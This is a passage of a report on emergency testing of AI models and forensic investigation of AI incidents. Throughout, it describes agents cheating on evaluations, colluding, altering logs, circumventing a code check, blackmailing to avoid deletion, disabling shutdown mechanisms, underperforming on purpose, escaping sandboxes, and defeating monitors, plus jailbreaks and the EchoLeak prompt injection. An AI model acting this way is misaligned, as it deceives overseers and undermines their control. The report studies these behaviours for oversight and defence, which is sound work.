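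Actual failure rates can be very low. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's blog post, describes a simulation that produced 34 serious flags for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a test of 299 runs would have had only a 17% chance of producing at least one serious flag.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, that the test resembles real use, and that somebody would notice the behaviour if it occurred. The runs in AISI's July incident were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The 10 bad runs out of 122 are therefore not 10 separate pieces of evidence. They were also unevenly spread across models, with nine in the 43 runs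 of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one in the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

By contrast, a single success can show that a model is capable of something. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded from this that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to. How reliably it could do so remained unclear, because one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Mythos Preview's three in ten is consistent with anything from 7% to 65%, so counting completed attacks cannot rank the two models. The average number of steps completed is more useful because even a failed run adds information. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

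Testers can save runs by stopping once the answer is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that does this. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that in a typical test of 200 questions asked ten times each, the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. It saves little when the worry is a rare behaviour, because under any stopping rule, 30 clean runs are too few to rule out something that happens once in a thousand runs.

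### How long real tests have taken

Evaluators have published few results from real emergencies, but their ordinary work gives some idea of how fast they work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports the fastest case, AISI's test of Mythos Preview. The slowest case is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a much broader study of four companies.

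| Tester and subject | Start of the count | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April 2026 | 13 April | 6 |
| AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Released 16 July 2026 | 23 July | 7 |
| AISI, attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations | System card published 3 September 2026 | 28 September | 25 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Released 16 June 2026 | 17 July | 31 |
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking | Released 6 November 2025 | 12 December | 36 |
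| CAISI, DeepSeek V3.1 | Released 21 August 2025 | 30 September | 40 |
| METR, four companies' internal models | Assessment began 16 February 2026 | 19 May | 92 |

The dates are only a rough guide to working speed. AISI may have had Mythos Preview before the announcement, in which case its testing may have taken longer than six days. Publication also takes time. CAISI (2026) finished its work on GLM-5.2 nine days before publishing the results, though officials could presumably have seen them before publication.

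Much of the difference comes from how much the testers tried to cover. According to CAISI, the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The oldest DeepSeek model, R1, had been public for eight months by then. The Kimi K3 assessment used one public benchmark and one cyber range, and the testers called it preliminary. They could do it in a week because the range, the software and the scores of earlier models already existed.

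AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra is the closest of these to an emergency evaluation. AISI built simulations after its agents misbehaved in July, to see whether other models would attempt similar attacks on open-source software. It found that GPT-6 Astra attempted them more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The result came exactly two months after the first alert.

None of these tests would have met the 72-hour deadline in the invoice example. A small team could probably get a rough answer in that time if it already had the model and a suitable test, and if it investigated only the most important question. No evaluator has yet publicly demonstrated this for a serious incident.

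### When anyone can download the model

Testers don't need permission to access an open-weight model. They can keep the exact version for years and run it without the developer seeing their questions. But the developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies, monitor what people do with them or ban a user, and anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusals.

A safeguard test matters less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because people can remove the refusals from an open model's weights. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) and found it moderately resistant. CAISI treated this result as a lower bound on misuse, because it had not tested a copy with the refusals removed. In an emergency, testers should probably assume that such a copy exists and measure what the model can do without safeguards.

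Nobody can recall an open model after its release, but officials can use the test result to warn likely victims, tell companies which flaws to fix first and prepare for attacks. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Testing the best closed models therefore gives some warning of what criminals will soon be able to run privately, though the warning is getting shorter.

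The best time to test an open-weight model is before its developer releases the weights. The Kimi K3 results appeared four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, when the model was available only through a hosted service. The hosting arrangements limited which tests AISI and CAISI could run.

In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the delay, and a specialist quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Two weeks would be long enough for a test like the one on Kimi K3, but not for CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2, which took 22 days.

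### Why tests expire

A test can no longer distinguish the best models from one another once they all get nearly everything right. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. In the same April 2026 evaluation, it failed to solve AISI's second cyber range, Cooling Tower. About a month later, a newer version solved it in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

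ExploitBench, a public test built by Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best score in CAISI's July 2026 assessment was 57%. GPT-6 Astra, which launched in September, scored 100%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that sells such tests, also reports perfect average scores in two of Irregular's own categories, but a score of 52% for evading detection. Once a model gets a perfect score, a test can still show that a weaker model lacks a dangerous ability, but it cannot measure how far the stronger model's ability exceeds what the test requires.

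Once a test is public, its answers can also end up in the text that developers use to train the next model. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra did well on that too, and found two flaws nobody had known about.

Private tests can greatly change an assessment of a model's capabilities, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests its developer chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. It scored 90% on a public science test, close to Opus 4.6's 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, while Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Leaked answers may explain part of the difference, but DeepSeek could also have reported the tests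 that suited it best, whereas CAISI had fixed its list of tests before seeing the results.

It is hard to keep a test private when using it on a closed model, because questions sent through the developer's ordinary service pass through the developer's computers. A government that wants some tasks to be fresh in an emergency may have to leave them unused until then.

Models also sometimes recognise a test or cheat on it. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sandbox and took some precautions to hide who was running it, but the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who one of the human operators was. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes long tasks in which some apparently successful agents had hacked the scoring or otherwise cheated.

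Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and a model can also look safer than it is if it behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists awareness of evaluations among the reasons that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. A test that copies a real incident may be especially easy to recognise once newspapers have covered the incident and later models have trained on the coverage.

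All this makes test suites expensive to maintain. One way to track models' hacking ability is to measure how long the tasks they can reliably complete would take a human. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the next models exceeded even the faster trend. Suppose the hardest task in a new suite is eight times as long as the tasks today's best models can handle. Models would be able to complete it after three doublings, which would take two years at the slower rate and about 14 months at the faster one.

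Testers also have to check every new task. Some of the tasks in AISI's July test had faulty instructions, which led the agents to conclude no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks this made them more likely to break the rules, though some agents did so even with correct instructions. After checking the new tasks, testers have to run older models on them too, or they can't compare the new model with earlier ones.

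### Whether anyone can validate these tests

Validation means checking a tool against known outcomes to measure its error before anyone relies on it. The USGS could test its earthquake estimates on decades of past earthquakes. Validating AI hacking tests in the same way would require a record of how much real damage each model had enabled. Such a record barely exists, and by the time one accumulates for a given model, its successors may score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

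Parts of the process can still be validated. Testers can reproduce published scores, as CAISI does. They can also compare results with another laboratory. AISI and CAISI, using largely different tasks, both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. That agreement is encouraging, but the results are not fully independent, because CAISI runs many of its tests on software that AISI wrote. Researchers can also check whether a detection method finds behaviour that was deliberately hidden in a model. In December 2025, AISI published a study of ten methods for catching models that deliberately underperform, in which one team hid the behaviour and another tried to find it.

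Stated margins of error don't cover every source of uncertainty. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, plus or minus 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 listed GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same test. The gap probably comes from a difference in set-up or scoring, which the margin did not include. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's statistical guidance separates accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. An emergency team usually needs the second. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

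The biggest gap is between test conditions and real ones. AISI's cyber ranges have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network. AISI plans to add defences, but until it does, comparisons between models are safer than absolute claims. For example, "about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6" is useful because thousands of people had already used Opus 4.6 for months, and officials had some idea of the resulting harm.

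Safeguard tests have the same trouble keeping up, because a developer can change its filters overnight. AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its defences, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The time AISI's experts needed to find such a jailbreak also rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, although they could still get past every system they tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

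### METR's pilot with four companies

Most of the tests above examine one model around the time of its release. An incident may instead begin inside a company, with a model the public has never seen. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR studied this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them.

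METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. To assess motive, it relied mainly on real incidents and on cheating during tests, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations. To assess opportunity, it drew partly on the work of a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring. The researcher could disable or fool some of the monitors with modest effort.

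METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running once the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected this to change within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR was unusually frank about the limits of the pilot:

- Any company could withdraw without the public knowing, until it had approved the use of its private information.
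- Companies could remove private details, and METR noted this only when it judged that the omission mattered to its conclusions.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.
- It depends on good relations with the companies, which affected how it designed the pilot and how hard it pushed back on redactions.

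The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could withdraw quietly, which would most tempt a company with something to hide, so the same terms would work badly in an emergency. The pilot is more useful as preparation for one. METR now has results for the internal models of early 2026, staff who have worked with all four companies, and some idea of what to request. If one of those companies had an incident, investigators could compare its new model with the one METR tested.

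### Who keeps the tests up to date

| Organisation | What it maintains | Access to closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Private hacking tasks, cyber ranges, tests of chemical and biological risks, free testing software | Voluntary |
| CAISSI | PortBench, a public set of 285 hacking challenges, private tests of safeguards and of agents' resistance to hijacking | Voluntary |
| METR | Long software tasks, open-ended challenges, a free system for running large tests | Voluntary |
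| EU AI Office | The power to evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so | Can be compelled |
| Developers | Internal tests for their own release decisions | Complete |

AISI probably has the strongest public suite of hacking tests. It has tested models since November 2023, and its £360 million in government funding is far more than the roughly $10 million The Star reports for the American centre, CAISI, this year. CAISI is officially tasked with leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and with working with defence and intelligence agencies on the rest. NIST says CAISI is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much a model improves what a person could do without it. Current tests are weakest at showing how much help an attacker needs, and the guidance would help with that.

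METR tests models before release as well as inside companies. Its *Updates* list includes summaries of such evaluations for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Unlike the others, the EU AI Office can demand access to a model, including its source code, under the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. But the Office has published much less testing than AISI, and in 2025 the Commission sought contractors, for about €9 million, to help it build tests for the most serious risks. Without tests ready to run, the Office's right of access would be of little use in the first week of an emergency.

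Developers can usually start soonest, because they already have the right version of the model and the computers to test it. OpenAI now requires a model like GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI staff may use it. After an incident, though, the developer would be testing its own product while deciding whether to withdraw it. An outside team could check the work much faster if the developer had already shared its test software and earlier results.

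## Preserving evidence and explaining a model's behaviour

Suppose a company discovers that its coding agent has deleted the software that monitors it. If the agent was trying to speed up a slow program without understanding what the deleted files did, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them would probably prevent a repeat. If the agent was trying to escape monitoring, it could look for a way round the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive controls. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by AI safety researchers, uses this example to argue for more work on model forensics, the investigation of why a model behaved as it did.

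The essay calls a harmful action a mistake if the AI system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and acted anyway. Capability tests cannot separate the two, because an agent that deletes files, for example, must be able to delete them in either case. Investigators need evidence from the incident itself, and much of it exists only if someone arranged beforehand to keep it.

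### What to record

| Record | What it helps investigators find out | Why they cannot recreate it later |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcript, with instructions, tool results and chain of thought | What the agent did and how it interpreted the situation | A rerun can produce different reasoning and actions |
| Time of each action, with user, session and model identifiers | The order of events, and which other users or agents were involved | The text of a transcript rarely shows when each step happened |
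| Snapshots of the file system | What the agent could see and what it changed | The agent and other programs keep overwriting files |
| Logs that the agent cannot alter | Whether the transcript is complete | A second record has to run alongside the first |
| Exact checkpoint and settings | How often the same model repeats the behaviour | Training and updates replace the model |
| Training data and a log of changes to it | Where the behaviour came from | Developers filter, reorder and discard data |

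*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) links records like these to possible causes. An incident may result from how the developer built the system, from the circumstances (such as a malicious web page) or from an error by the agent, such as misreading a request. According to the paper, a change log mainly helps investigate the developer's choices and a user's prompt mainly helps investigate the circumstances, while the chain of thought, the agent's actions and the timestamps help with all three kinds of cause. A company that can store only part of the record should probably start with the items that help with all three.

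Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, to show what happens without these records. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories described the flaw, but outsiders could not tell whether the model had failed to identify the instructions as coming from an unknown sender, or had identified this and followed them anyway. They also could not judge how well Microsoft's fix addressed the cause.

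*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that developers record the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Where several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping their records consistent. Without consistent records, it might be impossible to reconstruct what the agents did together, even if each company had a complete log of its own agent.

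### Protecting the logs

Many agents can edit files on the computer they run on, possibly including their own logs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. In simulated workplaces, Anthropic found cases of agents themselves altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

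A common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Each log entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

*fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n + fingerprint of entry n − 1)*

If someone edits an entry in a chained log, that entry's fingerprint and all the later ones stop matching. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate those fingerprints. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends checking the chain against a copy of a fingerprint that another party holds.

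A hash chain also cannot reveal an action that never entered the log, so the same paper recommends comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write. If an agent's log lists 13 payments and the bank lists 14, investigators know that the log is missing a payment, but they cannot detect actions missing from both records.

These protections need not slow agents down much. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that checking each action before the agent carried it out and creating a tamper-evident record added less than ten milliseconds. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that software should log each event as it happens instead of reconstructing the record when the task ends. If someone shuts an agent down during an incident, a record left until the end of the task might never be made.

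### Retention, privacy and trade secrets

When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers "zero data retention", under which they normally stored nothing.

Some incidents in 2026 took longer than thirty days to notice. Anthropic found its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police about two months after the model sent it. If a customer's agent had done the same under a 30-day policy, the provider would have deleted the transcript about a month before anyone looked for it. The retention period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice an incident and order deletion to stop.

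Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. Companies would keep logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it requires companies to guess where trouble will occur. Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may be impossible for customers with zero retention, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least keep out some people who would misuse the service.

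Keeping more data creates a security risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may contain personal data, the model's intermediate reasoning and details from login credentials, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. Encrypting the sensitive fields and limiting who can open them, and for what purpose, would help.

Trade secrets are another obstacle, since a full investigation may need the harness code, the unedited chain of thought and the training data. Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping complete ones for investigators, who could work at the company's offices or through a restricted connection to the model. The company and the investigators may need weeks to agree on these terms. They can agree much faster to stop deleting data, because keeping it reveals nothing, so the company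 should stop on the first day.

### How an investigation works

*Model Incrimination*, a paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, sets out a simple procedure. Investigators read a model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about why it acted as it did, then change its environment to test them. Aditya and Gerson, who led a related set of case studies, applied this approach to several open models.

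In one test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client was using the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added an unrequested warning to the email.

The investigators began by reading the model's reasoning from several runs, where they found references to human rights, securities law, the investors' interests and the lack of anyone checking the work. They treated each as a hypothesis about why the model behaved as it did.

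Resampling can narrow the search for what caused a model to misbehave. Investigators rerun the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript and count how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of continuations from step 40 and in 80% from step 41. Something at step 41 probably matters. In a long run, investigators can start in the middle and keep halving the stretch they search, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand steps if there is one main turning point. They can also resample individual sentences. In one case, DeepSeek's R1 model deceived people partly to stay consistent with what it had apparently done before. Removing the sentences about its identity from its reasoning cut the rate of deception from 47% to 33%, so those sentences contributed to the deception but did not fully explain it.

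Next, investigators change one feature of the situation at a time. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with routine legal text, Kimi K2.5's warnings stopped. Removing only the ethical content cut the warning rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Removing several motives together cut it to about 3%.

Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but it reduced warnings from 18% to 13% once other motives had been removed. An investigator who tested each feature only with everything else in place would have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

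A good hypothesis also predicts behaviour in situations investigators have not yet tried. If Kimi K2.5 acted mainly to hold the company publicly accountable, it should have warned a regulator or a journalist more often than it warned the company's own board. Instead, it warned the board in 88% of runs, a journalist in 29% and a regulator in 23%. The rates rose with the amount of money the recipient stood to lose, so ethics was the largest influence but not the only one.

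Asking the model why it acted is less reliable. Kimi K2.5 gave many reasons at once, and removing the one it cited most often did not have the largest effect. In a different test, Kimi K2 Thinking defended having read a secret file as legitimate 80% of the time, but never defended the same act when asked about someone else.

The last step is to judge whether the model knew its user would reject what it was doing. This judgement can't be checked against a known answer, so *Model Incrimination* relies on separate experiments that point to the same conclusion. The experiments should have different weaknesses, because five tests add little to one if the model could recognise all of them as tests.

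### The Kimi K2 Thinking case

The warning-shot essay describes a case involving Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI considered the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot AI released it in November 2025. The model had to make some small improvements to a software library. It had to set up an automatic check that blocks any change while the code contains certain errors, and then save a new file. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the new file.

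The model could fix all the errors, as instructed, or work around the check. It chose a workaround in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included the remark that "fixing the errors would be a lot of work", or an argument that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers first tested whether the model was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there was less to fix, and the shortcut rate did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors. A model that had misunderstood the task should sometimes answer that another worker in the same position ought to leave the errors alone, but this model never did. Both results suggest that the shortcut was deliberate.

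They then tested whether Kimi K2 Thinking knew that the developer would disapprove, since a model that knows this might try to hide what it did. They let the model choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would expose it. It did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly.

The researchers concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They were right to conclude no more than that, because the model might have recognised the test, failed to see that a narrow review would protect it, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover them up. The negative result is therefore only weak evidence against misalignment, although a positive result would have been strong evidence for it. The company could still act on the laziness, for example by blocking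 the workaround and rewarding completed work in training.

### Alarming acts with ordinary causes

The same essay collects ten cases of model behaviour that looked sinister until researchers found a more ordinary explanation. The best known involves blackmail. In tests by Hopman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs after learning that they planned to delete it. The prompt had told the model to analyse its situation and what this implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. Separately, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had almost no effect on how often it blackmailed people.

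These results weaken the claim that the model was trying to survive, but they do not make its behaviour harmless. The instruction never mentioned blackmail, and even without the instruction the model blackmailed people in 18% of runs, which would be unacceptable in any office.

| What the model did | What a closer look suggested |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after finding damaging claims about Anthropic | It treated the claims as a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore |
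| Models doing maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism | They were unsure which instruction came first, and stopped once the prompt made this clear |
| Gemini 3 Pro used tools that its instructions had ruled out | The permitted tool was broken, and the behaviour disappeared when the prompt covered that case |
| DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test | It often read a document about the consequences of high scores as an instruction to underperform |
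| Claude Mythos Preview took drastic steps that users would not have approved | It pursued the user's goal too zealously and gave too little weight to the risks |

As the last case shows, an agent that damages a system out of eagerness may do as much harm as one that intends to damage it. The explanation mainly affects the choice of remedy. Clearer instructions fixed the shutdown case, but overzealousness probably requires changes to training or tighter permissions.

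Researchers chose these ten cases to make a point, so they don't show how often suspicious behaviour is innocent. METR's study of four companies in early 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents included escaping from sandboxes, fabricating results and trying to cover their tracks. An investigator therefore has to begin without assuming that suspicious behaviour is either innocent or deliberate.

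### METR's questions for outside investigators

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published a framework for independent investigations. METR wants companies to log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with outside researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work. The table pairs METR's questions with the access that seems most useful for answering them.

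| Question | Most useful access |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and under what conditions? | Complete transcripts and interviews with staff |
| Which safeguards were active? | Interviews, system records and the original environment |
| How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident? | Unedited chains of thought |
| Did agents deceive people or collude with one another? | Transcripts from every agent involved |
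| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run the same models in altered situations |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Training data, software to search it, and earlier checkpoints |
| Will the company's planned fix deal with the cause? | The ability to test the model again after the fix |

The first four questions are about the past, so an investigator with good records can start on them immediately. The question about worse behaviour requires experiments on the model itself. It also matters most for deciding whether to keep using the model, because an agent that only stole test answers might have gone further given the chance.

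METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts for the public sooner, as the NTSB does when it publishes the facts of a crash long before it publishes the cause.

### Tracing behaviour to training

Finding the cause in the training data is probably the slowest part. With the data search that METR wants, investigators could count how often the model had done something similar during training. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests ablation, in which researchers remove part of the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

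Each ablation requires another training run, and causes can combine. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial, and could say only that together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales". Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 versions of the model. Investigators therefore need a way to choose which parts of the data to test.

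Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, investigated the origin of a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, an open model whose developer also published checkpoints from intermediate stages of training. By comparing checkpoints, Goodfire found that the behaviour appeared when the model was learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It ranked the pairs by how likely each was to have contributed. It then either removed the top 30,000 pairs or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated that stage of training from the saved checkpoint. It compared the resulting models with one retrained on the original data, using 120 new prompts.

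The saved checkpoint meant that Goodfire could repeat one stage instead of training the model from scratch. Checkpoints can also help investigators find rare behaviours. A model gives every possible next token a score, and another Goodfire method exaggerates the difference that training made to those scores:

*amplified score = score after training + α × (score after − score before)*

A larger α exaggerates the change more. In Goodfire's tests, amplification made some rare behaviours 10 to 300 times as common. A behaviour that normally appears once in a million runs would then take roughly 10,000 to 300,000 runs to find, instead of about three million. People don't use the amplified model, so the method can reveal what training encouraged but not how often it happens in practice. It also requires both checkpoints, so a company that kept only the final model cannot use it.

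### Finding the person behind an attack

In a misuse case, the model may have done exactly what someone asked, so investigators want to identify that person. The best evidence is usually in the provider's account records. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and location data with each log. Payment details and network addresses can link several accounts to one customer, and times that match between the provider's records and a victim's logs can link an account to an attack.

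A transcript alone can mislead investigators. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The hackers had told the model they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests. An investigator who had only those conversations might have taken them for a legitimate customer. Over ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts and notified victims. Some security specialists complained that it published too little technical evidence for others to check its attribution.

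Tracing an attack to an account also doesn't establish who was using it, because criminals can steal accounts, hide their location or buy access through a reseller. A careful group can divide its work among several providers so that no company sees the whole attack, which makes sharing information between companies unusually valuable. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports as the second-highest priority in AI security, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Companies would still need police or intelligence agencies to connect an online identity to a named person or a government.

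Account records don't help if the attacker runs an open-weight or stolen model on private machines, but a developer may still be able to show that the model was derived from its own. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, describes a test by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues that measures whether a suspect model's probabilities for the developer's training examples correlate with the order in which the developer's model saw them. The test works even after someone has trained the copy further, and it needs only part of the original sequence. However, the developer must have kept that sequence, and a match shows where the model came from but not who is using it.

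### Where the methods fail

Explaining a model's behaviour is difficult mainly because several motives can produce the same behaviour. A model that leaves a bug in its own monitoring software may be confused, lazy or hostile, and one incident rarely shows which. Investigators may also not think to test for the actual motive, as when Claude Opus 4.5 mistook unflattering news for an attack. The warning-shot essay questions how far models have motives in the human sense, since one part of a model may drive an action while another represents it as wrong. It therefore uses "motivation" to mean a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations. This definition is enough for choosing a remedy, but perhaps not for accusing a model of bad intent.

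More capable models could be harder to investigate if they misbehave only where they have a plausible excuse. They may also recognise the investigators' experiments. Aditya and Gerson found that Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but it issued warnings at almost the same rate whether or not it did. This is reassuring for that case, but it covers only suspicions the model wrote down.

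When investigators rerun an agent after an incident, live websites and people will not respond exactly as they did the first time. Another language model can imitate them, but then any difference in the agent's behaviour could come from the imitation. Saved copies of the original replies help only until the agent does something that has no recorded reply.

Most of these methods also begin with readable reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called the chance to monitor this reasoning a "fragile opportunity". *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways to lose it. Developers may penalise a model for suspicious reasoning, or accidentally let the reasoning influence its grades, and either can teach the model to write more acceptable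 reasoning. Future models may also do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that they never turn into words.

A model can need its written reasoning and still omit important information from it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of dependence on the chain of thought. They tested the three lowest levels and found monitoring failures at each. Investigators should therefore treat the reasoning as a source of leads and confirm those leads by experiment, as the Kimi researchers did.

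If models' reasoning becomes less useful, forensics may suffer sooner than monitoring. A monitor only has to check for something chosen in advance, such as whether an agent is cheating, while an investigator uses the reasoning to discover which questions to ask. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish indicators for five conditions that monitoring depends on. This would give investigators some warning if a new model's reasoning had become less useful, before they had to rely on it.

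Validation is at an early stage. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess when asked directly. Researchers can therefore score a method against a known answer, as in AISI's study of models that deliberately underperform. However, implanted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than behaviour that arises by itself.

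The warning-shot essay suggests a closer test of judgements about intent. Researchers would create two cases of the same harmful action, one deliberate and one accidental, and see whether an investigation incriminates only the deliberate one. In a rough version, one model knowingly sends money to an address that differs from a friend's by a single letter. The other model pays the friend correctly, but the researchers then change the address throughout its transcript so that it appears to have paid the wrong person by mistake.

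### Who investigates now

Developers do most of this work because they hold the models and the records. Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, include follow-up investigations of strange behaviour. Researchers at Google DeepMind have investigated Gemini, and one of them, Neel Nanda, also advised Aditya and Gerson. Developers have an interest in a reassuring answer, as they do in emergency testing.

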